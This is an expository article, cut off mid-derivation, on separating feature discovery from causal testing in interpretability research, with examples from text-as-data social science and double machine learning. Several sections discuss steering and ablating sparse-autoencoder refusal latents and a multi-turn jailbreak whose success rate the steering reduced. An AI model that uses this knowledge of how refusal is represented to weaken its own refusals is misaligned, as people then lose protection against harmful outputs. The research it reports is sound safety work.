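# Discovering interpretability features on one data split and testing their causal effects on another

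## What does it mean to say that a feature causes a model's behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the internal computations of neural networks relate to their behaviour. Much of the work has two steps. Researchers search a model's internal states for a pattern that accompanies some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and then alter that pattern while the model runs to see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can use the same data, usually a collection of prompts, for both steps. Sample splitting instead uses one part of the data for the search and another for the causal test. The benefit of splitting depends on what it means to say that the pattern causes the behaviour.

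### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds two updates to it. One comes from attention, which moves information between positions, and the other comes from a small network called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the residual stream after any layer as the input vector plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. An activation, written h, is the residual stream vector at one layer and one position for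 one input.

Single entries of h are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activation space proposed to represent properties. If a direction d represents a property, the projection of h onto d should measure how strongly the property is present, and adding a multiple of d to h should change the model's output accordingly. A possible explanation for the mixed responses of single entries is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than the activation space has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat this linear view of features as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and they regard superposition as unproven in large models.

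### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that proposes candidate directions without needing labelled examples. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero:

z = σ(W h + c)

Here W and c are learned, and σ is a function that sets weak responses to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, and whatever it fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error e:

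h = b + D z + e

The vector b is a constant offset. Each column of D is a decoder direction d_j, and the columns together are the dictionary. A latent is one learned unit j, with its activation value z_j and direction d_j. Training makes the squared length of e small while keeping few latents active at a time. In an example used again below, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents on one layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and allowed 32 to be active at once.

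*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder's training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not finding the structure a researcher has in mind. The objective doesn't refer to refusal or any other concept a person might care about, so a label such as "refusal latent" is a hypothesis that someone adds after training.

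### Editing an activation

To test such a hypothesis, researchers change the activation partway through a run and let the later layers carry on from the changed value. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write every intervention of this sort in one form, h → h + Δ(h), where Δ(h) is the edit. For a single latent at a single position, with a decoder direction of length one, the usual edits are these:

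| Intervention | Edit Δ(h) | Effect on the latent's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | −z_j d_j | Removes it |
| Steering | ε d_j | Adds a fixed amount ε of the direction |
| Patching | (z_j* − z_j) d_j | Replaces z_j with its value z_j* from another prompt |

Steering in this form makes the same edit on every prompt, while ablation makes a large edit where the latent is strongly active and none where it is inactive. Some researchers ablate to the latent's average value instead of zero, and O'Brien and colleagues steer by clamping, which means holding z_j at a chosen constant.

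All these edits leave e alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues show why that matters. Let z′ be the list of latent values after the change. If the researcher keeps the error term, the new activation is

h′ = b + D z′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

so the activation moves only by the decoded change in the latents. If z′ equals z, nothing happens, as it should. A researcher who passes on b + Dz′ without e has altered the model before touching any latent, and the measured effect then mixes the intended edit with the damage from imperfect reconstruction. Practice varies here. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) retains the error term when it inserts autoencoders into a model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablate refusal latents by decoding the altered list and using the result in place of the original activation, which drops e. Keeping e has its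 own limit: the edited activation may still be one that no ordinary prompt would ever produce.

### The average effect of an edit

Measuring a feature's effect requires an outcome. A common choice is the log-probability of a given answer, F(h), which the rest of the network computes from the activation h. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at probability 0.349. Ablating one latent at every position except the first raises this probability to 0.403. The log-probability increases by ln(0.403/0.349), about 0.14, so the latent had been slightly lowering the probability of "Turkish" on this prompt.

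One prompt says little about a behaviour. The quantity of interest is usually the average effect over a population of prompts:

τ(Δ) = E[F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H)]

Capital H is the activation for a prompt drawn at random from the population, taken at every position the edit changes, and E is the average over such draws. For refusal, F could be the log-probability of a typical opening of a refusal. It could also be 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it complies, in which case τ is the change in the refusal rate. The population is part of the definition of τ because an edit that raises refusal by 30 percentage points among harmful requests may have a quite different effect among ordinary ones. Even within one population, an average near zero may hide large effects in opposite directions.

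### Three different claims about a refusal latent

A latent that appears to mark refusal may simply correlate with it. Joad and colleagues choose their latents by this correlation. They take harmful prompts that the model refused and benign prompts that it answered, compute the share of prompts in each group on which a latent is active, and rank latents by the difference. A latent active on 80% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.7. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss the refusal case in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* and argue that such a result shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer, not that the layer computes it.

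A stronger claim is that editing the latent changes refusal. This is a claim about τ, and only an intervention tests it directly. A latent's correlation with refusal can differ greatly from its effect on refusal. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful edit shows that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not establish that the edit acts on *the* refusal mechanism.

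The strongest claim is that the unedited model uses this latent when it refuses. A successful edit alone does not establish this, as a three-number example from Lamsiyah and colleagues shows. Let the activation be (2, 0, 1) on prompt A and (0, 0, 0) on prompt B, and let the output be the sum of the second and third entries. The output is then 1 on A and 0 on B, and the third entry accounts for the whole difference. Now patch from A into B along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation on B becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, as on A. The patch reproduces the behaviour without changing the third entry. It does so because the difference between the prompts in the first entry, which does not affect the output, changes the second entry, which is zero on both prompts before the patch.

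A researcher can also wrongly conclude that a feature has no causal role. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a preliminary check in which ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to accompany, and attributes this to several features carrying the same behaviour. A feature may therefore contribute to a model's refusals even if removing it alone has almost no effect.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature causing a behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues adopt what they call a pragmatic view, on which a feature mediates a behaviour if intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour. On this view, saying that the model uses a feature to produce a behaviour is equivalent to saying that editing the feature reliably changes that behaviour. Joad and colleagues describe their edits to refusal directions more cautiously, as tests of relevance that do not establish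 causal mediation. The cautious wording is better, given the three-number example. Someone who plans to steer a model still needs to know the average effect of an edit.

### Identification, estimation and overfitting

A study of this kind can go wrong in what statisticians call its estimand, its identification or its estimation. The estimand is the exact quantity the study sets out to measure, for instance τ for clamping one latent to a given value over a given population of harmful prompts. The estimand is identified if an unlimited amount of the available kind of evidence would determine its value. Estimation means approximating that value from a finite sample. In a 1949 passage quoted in *A general theory of identification* (2020), the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished the variability of finite samples from the limits on inference "even from an infinite number of observations".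 *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) adds that identification always rests on stated causal assumptions.

The refusal latent shows the difference between identification and estimation. With unlimited records of the latent's activity and the model's responses, but no edits, a researcher would know the correlation exactly. The effect of an edit would still be unknown because, as Joshi and colleagues observe, an earlier layer could encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusals. If the researcher can run the model with and without the edit, τ is identified, since running both versions on every prompt in the population would give its value. The researcher has only a few hundred prompts, so τ must still be estimated for the whole population. The claim that the unedited model uses the latent may not be identified even after the edit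 has succeeded.

Overfitting is the estimation error of mistaking a chance pattern in the discovery sample for one that holds in the population. Searching through many candidates makes it likely. For example, suppose 1,000 latents have nothing to do with refusal, each is active on a random half of all prompts, and we score them on 32 refused and 32 answered prompts. Each latent has roughly a 1 in 540 chance of being active on at least 12 more refused prompts than answered ones. About two should reach that gap by chance and head the ranking, even though their expected gap on fresh prompts is zero.

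Such patterns also appear in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on a language model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several summary directions in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the conventional 5% significance level. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove correlations of this kind. However, a simple classifier trained on the random activations predicted sentiment with some success even on sentences left out of its training, which chance in the sample is unlikely to explain. Random weights still pass along information about which words a sentence contains, so the classifier's result is real, but it is not evidence that the network computes sentiment. Testing on fresh data therefore exposes the chance correlations but does not rule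 out the classifier's result.

### One set of prompts, used twice

O'Brien and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose a feature and to report its effect. They had Phi-3 Mini refuse a single request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and collected the 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped each latent to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts drawn at random from the test set of Wild Guard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests. The model refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts without steering, 97% with latent 22373 clamped, and 84% with the next best latent. Clamping 39 of the 52 latents lowered the refusal rate. They selected latent 22373, and their main results report that steering with it raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 58.33% to 96.02%.

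So the benchmark's test set was used both to pick the winning latent and to produce the headline measure of its performance. Picking the largest of 52 noisy measurements favours candidates whose errors happen to be upward, and measuring the winner again on the same prompts repeats those errors. The harm here was probably slight, because a rise of nearly 38 points is far more than luck in 250 prompts could produce. Steering the latent also cut the average success rate of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that was not used to rank the candidates, from 55.92% to 32.58%. Smaller gains are less reliable. Another latent in the same search raised refusals from 57.5% to 60%, and a researcher who had selected it and reported that gain from those 250 prompts could easily have been reporting noise.

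The obvious remedy is to divide the prompts beforehand. Researchers find, select, label and tune latents on a discovery split. After fixing every choice, they use a test split once to estimate the effect. Guo and colleagues do this with 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. Other fields developed similar designs earlier. Social scientists who study text learn a codebook function, the rule that turns a document into a measured variable, on one part of their data and estimate effects on the rest. Econometricians use cross-fitting, which rotates the roles of the parts. These methods address problems that only partly resemble an experiment on activations, so they may not protect equally well here. The question is which errors in a causal claim about a feature a held-out split prevents, and which remain.

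## Why do causal studies of text separate discovery from estimation?

Social scientists who experiment with text often decide what to measure only after reading it. Suppose a survey asks people why an offender should or should not go to prison, and a researcher wants to know whether some fact about the offender changes their reasons. The researcher has to turn the answers into variables before comparing them, but seldom knows in advance which variables to use. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) showed that learning the variables from the same answers used to estimate the effect creates two problems, and proposed splitting the data to avoid both. The journal version, *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022), keeps this argument but changes some of the terms, one assumption and several results. Causal studies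 of text are still uncommon. According to *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology* (2026), much social-science work with text is descriptive, classifying documents or looking for themes.

### The codebook function

A codebook function, g, turns a text into the low-dimensional measure used as treatment or outcome. In an example from Egami and colleagues, researchers ask how candidates' biographies affect their popularity. Every biography is unique, so the researchers can't estimate the effect of each one. They can instead ask whether it matters that a candidate is a lawyer, using a g that codes each biography as 1 or 0. One version of g looks for the word "lawyer", and another also accepts "JD", "attorney" and "law school". In other studies, g might sort texts into several categories or give the share of each text devoted to each of several topics.

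Researchers find g by reading some of the texts, by training a classifier on texts that people have labelled, or by running an algorithm that groups texts without labels. Egami and colleagues argue that there is no one true g in the data for these methods to recover. A researcher studying how voters respond to door-to-door canvassing could legitimately measure the tone of their replies, the topics they raise or whether they mention privacy. Researchers can still judge whether g suits the question and matches its label. These two aims can conflict, because a broad label makes a finding sound more important, but a narrow one usually describes g better.

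### The effect that the study should estimate

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns each person i to treatment (T_i = 1) or control (T_i = 0). Let Y_i(1) be the person's outcome under treatment and Y_i(0) the outcome under control. These are the person's potential outcomes, and the difference between them is the effect on that person. Nobody can observe both, so researchers usually aim for the average treatment effect, E[Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]. In a randomised experiment, three assumptions identify it:

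- **SUTVA**, the stable unit treatment value assumption: each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. If T lists everyone's assignments, then Y_i(T) = Y_i(T_i).
- **Ignorability**: a person's assignment is independent of that person's potential outcomes.
- **Positivity**: every treatment has some chance of occurring, so Pr(T_i = t) > 0 for each t.

Proper randomisation guarantees ignorability and positivity. SUTVA is a separate assumption that people do not affect one another and that the treatment has no hidden versions. If the outcome is a text, the researcher applies g to it, and the average effect on category k is

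ATE_k = E[g(Y_i(1))_k − g(Y_i(0))_k]

This definition takes g as given.

### Four people and six possible experiments

Egami and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong when g is not given with an imaginary experiment on four people. Each person would write about one topic if treated and another if not:

| Person | Topic under treatment | Topic under control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate morals | Taxes |
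| 2 | Candidate morals | Taxes |
| 3 | Polarization | Immigration |
| 4 | Polarization | Immigration |

The researcher treats two people at random, reads the four answers and creates a category for every topic that appears. There are six ways to choose the two people. If the researcher treats persons 1 and 2, the answers mention only morals and immigration, so g has those two categories. If the researcher treats persons 3 and 4, the two categories are taxes and polarization instead. Each of the other four assignments produces all four topics. The list of outcomes in the study therefore depends on who receives the treatment.

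Treatment leads two of the four people to mention candidate morals, so the true average effect on mentions of that topic is 0.5. If the researcher had fixed all four categories beforehand, the difference between the treated and control groups would be 1 when persons 1 and 2 are treated, 0 when persons 3 and 4 are treated, and 0.5 in the other four cases. The average over the six assignments is 0.5, so the estimator is unbiased. If the researcher instead discovers the categories from the experiment, the assignment that treats persons 3 and 4 has no morals category and contributes no estimate to the average.

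Looking only at experiments that produce the same codebook doesn't reliably help. The codebook with just morals and immigration arises only when persons 1 and 2 are treated, and then the estimate for morals is always 1, twice the true effect. Conditioning on that codebook fixes who was treated, so the assignment is no longer random.

The 2018 preprint calls this an analyst-induced SUTVA violation. The four people don't influence one another, but the analyst makes their measured outcomes depend on one another by learning g from all of them. The appendix defines the violation formally. Let J be the set of people whose texts the analyst uses to learn g, T_J their assignments and Y_J(T_J) the texts they write. The coded outcome of person i is then g(Y_i(T_i), Y_J(T_J)). Now imagine a second randomisation, T_J′, in which person i gets the same treatment as before but at least one other person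 does not. A violation occurs if

g(Y_i(T_i), Y_J(T_J)) ≠ g(Y_i(T_i′), Y_J(T_J′)), even though Y_i(T_i) = Y_i(T_i′).

Person i's text is the same in both cases but gets a different code because other people received different treatments. The violation can also occur with fixed categories, because a classifier can learn different rules for assigning texts to them.

Egami and colleagues treat this as an identification problem. Bias, variance and consistency describe how an estimator behaves over repeated randomisations, so they are meaningless if each randomisation can define a different outcome. A larger experiment wouldn't necessarily help, since its codebook would still depend on one assignment. Arguably, the study has no estimand until someone fixes the codebook function g. The 2022 version calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference with Latent Variables", a name that covers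 any measure learned from data but is less specific about the cause.

### Overfitting is a separate problem

A researcher can know exactly what each codebook measures and still overfit. Suppose they write 20 codebooks before an experiment, each with a well-defined average effect, and all 20 effects are zero. If they test each effect independently at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If they then report only a significant result, they have mistaken noise for an effect.

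Deliberately searching for a significant result makes this worse, but Egami and colleagues stress that honest researchers face the same risk. Researchers refine a coding rule, retrain a classifier or change the number of topics because the first version was hard to interpret, and each revision is another chance to fit the sample. Text allows many more such revisions than an ordinary survey variable. People also easily find a plausible meaning for a category that arose by chance, so reading the documents carefully may not reveal the error.

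### Fixing the codebook before estimating the effect

The remedy is to learn g from one set of documents, J, and estimate the effect on a separate set, I. Egami and colleagues give the procedure in five steps:

1. **Split the documents at random.** Half in each part is the default. A larger discovery split allows a more detailed g, while a larger test split gives a more precise estimate. The test split should represent the population of interest, but the discovery split may include other documents that are similar enough to help.
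2. **Discover g.** The researcher may try as many versions as are useful on the discovery split. Even preprocessing must exclude the test documents.
3. **Validate and label g on the discovery split.** This includes reading documents to check that the labels fit. The researcher then fixes the labels, example documents, keywords and plan of analysis, including any correction for multiple tests.
4. **Apply g to the test split and estimate the effect.** This happens once.
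5. **Check g on the test split.** The researcher examines whether g still measures the labelled concept there, but can no longer change it.

The 2018 preprint adds a sixth step, repeating the whole process on a new sample if possible. Both versions suggest that a survey firm or another third party could hold the test data, so readers can trust that nobody looked at them early.

In step 4, the estimator depends on the role of the text. If the text is the outcome, the estimated effect on category k is

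mean of g_J(Y_i)_k among people in I with T_i = 1, minus the same mean among those with T_i = 0.

The subscript J shows that g came from the discovery split. If the text is the treatment, let X_i be the text that person i reads and Y_i the person's response, such as a rating of the candidate. For a binary g, the estimated effect is

mean of Y_i among people in I with g_J(X_i) = 1, minus the mean among those with g_J(X_i) = 0.

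The function g must use only the text. Egami and colleagues analyse survey answers with a structural topic model, which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The model can also use information about whether the writer was treated to estimate the mixture. They leave this information out when they apply g, because otherwise two identical answers could receive different codes if only one of the writers was treated.

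Once g is fixed, g_J(Y_i) is an ordinary measured outcome, and random assignment in the test split makes the expected difference between the groups equal ATE_k. In the four-person example, if an earlier group had supplied the four categories, the estimates for candidate morals would average 0.5 over the six assignments. A different discovery split could lead to different categories, which would change the effect being estimated but wouldn't bias its estimate. Fixing g also keeps the search from raising the false positive rate. A researcher who tries 20 useless codebooks on the discovery split and tests one of them on fresh data has a 5% chance of a false positive instead of 64%.

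### Could researchers avoid splitting the data?

A researcher could solve both problems by writing the codebook before seeing any documents, but that codebook may miss what people actually say, and learning this is often the reason for collecting open-ended answers. Another option is to assume that the analyst would have arrived at the same g under every possible randomisation, which means replacing "≠" with "=" in the notation above for all assignments T_J and T_J′. Egami and colleagues note that the conditions for such stability are hard to meet and that the assumption does not solve overfitting.

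Their simulations, which fitted topic models to repeated samples from 13,246 posts on six American political blogs, give some indirect evidence on stability. The average share of text about Barack Obama or about war was reasonably stable in samples of 5,000 posts, but less so in samples of 1,000. The estimated differences between liberal and conservative blogs also varied substantially. The simulations changed the sample of documents, not the assignment of a treatment, so they don't test the assumption directly. But they suggest that assuming a stable g would be risky with a few hundred or a thousand texts.

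Splitting leaves less data for both discovery and estimation, since each half serves only one purpose. Double machine learning recovers this loss through cross-fitting, which swaps the roles of the two halves and averages the estimates. This works poorly for discovered measures, because a researcher who has studied one half can't forget it before studying the other, and the two halves may lead to different concepts. If they do, the average might not describe any single effect.

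### Three experiments on attitudes to immigration

Egami and colleagues applied the procedure to three versions of a survey experiment. Respondents read about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally. In the control condition, he had never been in prison. In the treatment condition, he had served two earlier sentences, one for a violent crime, and had been deported. Respondents said whether he should go to prison and then explained why in their own words.

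The first version used a telephone survey of 1,300 people conducted in 2000. Interviewers asked only those who opposed prison for their reasons. The treatment could affect who opposed prison, so the treated and control respondents who gave reasons were not strictly comparable. Splitting the data can't fix that. The second version, an online survey of 1,299 people in 2017, asked everyone for reasons.

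The second experiment failed at the last step of the procedure. The researchers had tried to label their topics using three categories chosen in advance: prison, deportation and allowing the man to stay. When they applied g to the test split, they realised that some labels were inaccurate and that the answers suggested additional categories. They couldn't correct the labels without letting the test data shape the measure, so they ran a third experiment with 1,094 new respondents. This time two team members labelled the topics independently and agreed on final labels before applying g to the test split.

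The third experiment had 11 topics. Learning about the man's criminal history led people to write more about maximum punishment, deportation and sending him back. People in the control group were more likely to write that he should be allowed to stay or that the punishment should depend on the circumstances. The 2018 preprint also reports qualitatively similar effects from the second experiment, while the 2022 version omits them because of the poor labels. Omitting them is safer because, although the second experiment still measured the treatment's effect on certain patterns of words, the researchers could no longer say with confidence what those patterns meant.

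### When the text is the treatment

If the text is the treatment, a split is not enough. A researcher can randomly decide who reads which biography but can't randomly add military service to a biography while leaving everything else about it unchanged. The 2018 preprint therefore adds a sufficiency assumption: texts with the same value of g must produce the same average response. In symbols,

E[Y_i(X)] = E[Y_i(X′)] whenever g(X) = g(X′).

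Suppose g records only whether a biography mentions military service. One biography states that the candidate served, and another adds that the candidate was dishonorably discharged. Both have g = 1, but readers will probably respond to them differently, so g is not sufficient.

The 2022 version replaces sufficiency with a condition from Fong and Grimmer (2023), *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, that allows other properties of the text to matter. Either Z, the property that g measures, must be statistically independent of B, the unmeasured properties that affect readers, or B must have no average effect on the response. Fong and Grimmer also require every value of B to occur both with and without Z. Dishonorable discharge fails that requirement because it can't occur in a truthful biography of someone who never served. In such cases, they recommend measuring the extra property and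 adjusting for it, or treating it as part of what "military service" means in the study.

A numerical example from Fong and Grimmer shows how much an unmeasured property can distort an estimate. Researchers randomly assign campaign adverts to people to learn whether negative adverts reduce turnout. They record whether an advert is negative but not whether it is about policy:

| Advert | Share of adverts | Turnout among viewers |
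|---|---|---|
| Not negative, not about policy | 20% | 40% |
| Not negative, about policy | 40% | 50% |
| Negative, not about policy | 30% | 35% |
| Negative, about policy | 10% | 39% |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 percentage points for adverts that are not about policy and by 11 points for those that are. Half of all adverts are about policy, so the average effect is −8 points. But average turnout is 36% among people who saw a negative advert and 46.7% among the rest, a difference of −10.7 points. This simple comparison exaggerates the effect because policy adverts raise turnout and are much rarer among the negative ones.

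The larger number estimates a different effect. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that have a feature from the effect of the feature itself. Showing people a negative advert from this collection instead of another advert would lower turnout by 10.7 points on average, and random assignment is enough to establish that. To attribute the whole difference to negativity, researchers also need the assumption about B. Holding out data doesn't justify that assumption, because policy adverts are rarer among the negative ones in both splits, and adding viewers to the test split would only make the estimate of −10.7 more precise.

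This problem is common in published research. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text treatments from two leading political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% had designs in which another property of the text could be confounded with the treatment. They suggest using many different texts for each treatment, so that researchers can later measure a suspected property and adjust for it.

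They tried this in a survey about whether the United States should support protesters in Hong Kong, using 100 versions of an argument that the country had made a commitment to the territory. The argument raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale in 2019 and by 2.7 points in a repeat in 2020. Texts with this argument also mentioned dates more often, which might have explained part of the effect. Because the wording varied, the researchers could adjust for dates, and the estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points.

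Adjustment made more difference in a study of Donald Trump's tweets, although it used separate data for discovery and estimation. Fong and Grimmer let an algorithm find types of tweet in two thirds of the data and used the remaining third to estimate their effects. Tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton lowered Democrats' ratings by 45 points on a scale from −200 to 200. Adjusting for whether the tweet's wording was positive reduced the estimate to 34 points. It isn't obvious which estimate is better. Fong and Grimmer warn against adjusting for properties that are part of the treatment, such as the tone of a negative advert. An attack on an opponent is hard to write in positive words, so the smaller estimate may leave out some of the effect of attacking.

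### The same label, two opposite effects

Egami and colleagues also studied which features of consumer complaints lead to a timely response, using 113,424 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US government agency that passes complaints on to companies. With so many documents, they could use 10% (about 11,000) for discovery and keep 90% for precise estimates. Their algorithm, the supervised Indian buffet process, finds yes-or-no features that help predict both the words in a text and the outcome. On the test split, they inferred the features from the words alone, because features inferred partly from the outcome would be related to it by construction.

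The two versions of the study report opposite effects for detailed complaints. The 2018 preprint has eight features, and the one labelled "detailed complaint" makes a prompt response more likely. The 2022 version has five features, and the one labelled "Detailed" makes one less likely. The keywords for both features include "letter", "request" and "time".

The other features may explain this, because the analysis estimates each effect while holding the rest of the codebook constant. The earlier codebook has a separate feature for debt collection, which lowered the chance of a prompt response, but the later one does not. If detailed complaints often concern debt collectors, the later estimate for "Detailed" could partly reflect debt collectors' slower responses.

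The complaints were also not randomly assigned. Companies might respond more slowly to some groups of customers, and those groups might write about different subjects. Egami and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that many of the effects are too large for such confounding alone to explain. The reversal makes that argument less reassuring. Each estimate may be correct for its own codebook, but a reader who relied on the label would draw opposite conclusions from the two versions.

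### When a language model proposes the outcomes

A language model can now do much of the discovery. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) give a model the texts in the discovery split, labeled by group, and ask it to propose themes that distinguish the groups and a scale for scoring each theme. The researcher can drop or rewrite themes before anyone opens the test split. Modarressi et al. doubt that fixing the whole algorithm in advance would work, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. They propose that researchers instead commit to the themes while a third party keeps the test data.

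The researchers tried the method on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, using 100 for discovery and 100 for testing. One researcher had sorted the abstracts into two groups by personal interest, so the study examined differences between groups of texts, not the effect of a treatment. Because this grouping was private, the model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, hadn't seen the group labels during training.

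Before looking for themes, they checked whether the groups differed at all. Gemini assigned 86% of the test abstracts to the correct group. Always guessing the larger group would have been right for 71%. None of 10,000 random reshuffles of the group labels produced as large an improvement. Gemini then proposed five themes, and a second researcher scored the test abstracts on each from 0 to 3. The largest difference was in the emphasis on causal effects, which averaged 1.45 in the group of interest and 0.24 in the other.

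Gemini also scored the test abstracts, and for one theme its scores pointed in the opposite direction from the researcher's. The theme was how far an abstract concerned microeconomics, the study of individual markets and decisions:

| Scorer | Abstracts of interest | Other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The difference between the groups in Gemini's scores is smaller than its standard error, so the reversal alone could be due to chance. But both scorers read the same abstracts, and Gemini's average for the second group was less than half the researcher's, so the two evidently applied the label differently.

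Modarressi and colleagues give a simpler example of the same error. A model proposes "text talks about cars" as a theme but counts any text that mentions a vehicle, including a boat. A held-out test could correctly show that the model's scores differ between treatment and control, even though the treatment led people to write about boats, not cars. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that people must do the final scoring.

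People can score only a random part of the test split if the model scores all of it. The researcher uses the documents scored by both to estimate how much the model's errors distort the difference between the groups, then subtracts this amount from the difference in the model's scores. If the human scores are correct, the result is unbiased however poor the model's scores are, but poor model scores make it less precise.

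## How does cross-fitting work in double machine learning?

Double machine learning also keeps the data used for learning apart from the data used for estimation, but it starts from a treatment and an outcome the researcher has already defined. It estimates the treatment's effect when many other variables influence both, in ways too complicated for a simple formula. In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) built the method from two older statistical ideas. Neyman orthogonality makes the estimate insensitive to small prediction errors, and cross-fitting keeps each unit's own outcome out of the prediction for that unit.

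### The partially linear model

Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, illustrate the method with a study of MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The study asks how much sooner workers take up a job if it pays more. Let T be the logarithm of the reward, Y the logarithm of the time until someone takes the job, and X everything else on record about the job, including its written description. Difficult jobs may pay more and also attract fewer workers, so a plain comparison of well-paid and badly paid jobs could mislead. The partially linear model is

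Y = θT + q(X) + U, with E[U | X, T] = 0

T = m(X) + V, with E[V | X] = 0

Here θ is the effect of interest, and q(X) is the influence of the job's other characteristics on the waiting time. The function m(X) gives the expected reward for a job with characteristics X, V is the part of the reward that X does not predict, and U is the remaining noise. The model is only partly linear because the reward enters through a single coefficient, θ, while q and m can take any shape.

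If we estimate q with machine learning, subtract the estimate from Y and regress the remainder on T, we get a poor estimate of the treatment effect. Machine learning methods usually regularise, meaning they pull predictions towards simpler patterns to avoid fitting noise. This makes the estimate of q systematically wrong in places, and because X also predicts T, the regression attributes some of that error to the treatment.

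Double machine learning makes two predictions instead. The nuisance functions are m(X), the expected treatment, and ℓ(X) = E[Y | X], the expected outcome. With hats for estimates, the residual-on-residual estimator is

θ̂ = Σ (T_i − m̂(X_i))(Y_i − ℓ̂(X_i)) / Σ (T_i − m̂(X_i))²

This is the slope from regressing the unpredicted part of the outcome on the unpredicted part of the treatment. It works because ℓ(X) = θm(X) + q(X), so subtracting ℓ(X) from Y removes the complicated function q and leaves θV + U, in which the slope on V is θ. In ordinary linear regression, the same procedure gives exactly the usual coefficient.

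### Why small prediction errors matter only through their product

Let Δm and Δℓ be the errors in the two estimated functions. If the predictions come from separate data, then in a large sample the residual-on-residual estimator misses θ by

(E[Δm Δℓ] − θ E[Δm²]) / E[(T − m̂(X))²]

Each term in the numerator is either the product of the two errors or the square of the treatment error, so modest errors produce a much smaller bias.

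For example, suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, m(X) = X, V has variance 1, the true effect is zero, and both predictions are wrong by 0.1X. The obvious approach, which subtracts only the estimate of q, has a bias of −0.05, while the residual-on-residual estimator has a bias of about 0.01. If better predictions halve both errors, the first bias halves to −0.025, while the second falls to a quarter, about 0.0025.

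Neyman orthogonality is the general form of this property. Estimators of this kind solve an equation in which the average of some function, called a score, equals zero at the true effect. The score for the residual-on-residual estimator is

ψ = (Y − ℓ(X) − θ(T − m(X))) (T − m(X))

A score is Neyman orthogonal if a small change in the nuisance functions, starting from their true values, leaves its average unchanged to first order. If η stands for the true nuisance functions and Δ for any error in them, the condition is

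∂/∂λ E[ψ(θ, η + λΔ)] = 0 at λ = 0

For the obvious approach, whose score is (Y − q(X) − θT)T, this derivative equals −E[Δq(X) T], which is generally not zero when X predicts T. For the residual score, the derivative is zero because every term multiplies an error that depends only on X by a residual that averages zero at each value of X.

This gives a rough target for prediction accuracy. Sampling error in θ̂ shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/2), where n is the sample size, and the bias must shrink faster for confidence intervals to be reliable. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore require the typical error in each nuisance function to shrink faster than n^(-1/4), since the product of two such errors shrinks faster than n^(-1/2). With 10,000 observations, n^(-1/4) is 0.1 and n^(-1/2) is 0.01. In a randomised experiment with known treatment probabilities, Δm is zero, so even a poor outcome prediction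 causes no bias if it was fitted on other units.

It is uncertain whether real learners meet the n^(-1/4) condition. Chernozhukov and colleagues say many methods can achieve this rate if the nuisance functions have a suitable structure, such as depending on only a few variables. Ahrens and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that many guarantees do not cover standard software with default settings, and that no known method reaches the rate for a high-dimensional function without some simplifying structure. When they re-analysed the MTurk study, reasonable choices of learner gave substantially different estimates. Their caution matters for research using text, because researchers seldom know which simplifying structure their documents have.

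### When a unit's own outcome enters its prediction

Orthogonality doesn't help if the predictor has already absorbed the outcome it is supposed to predict. A randomised experiment shows this most clearly, because it has no confounding to complicate matters. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each unit gets the treatment (T_i = 1) or not (T_i = 0), and the true effect is θ. If μ is the average outcome, then

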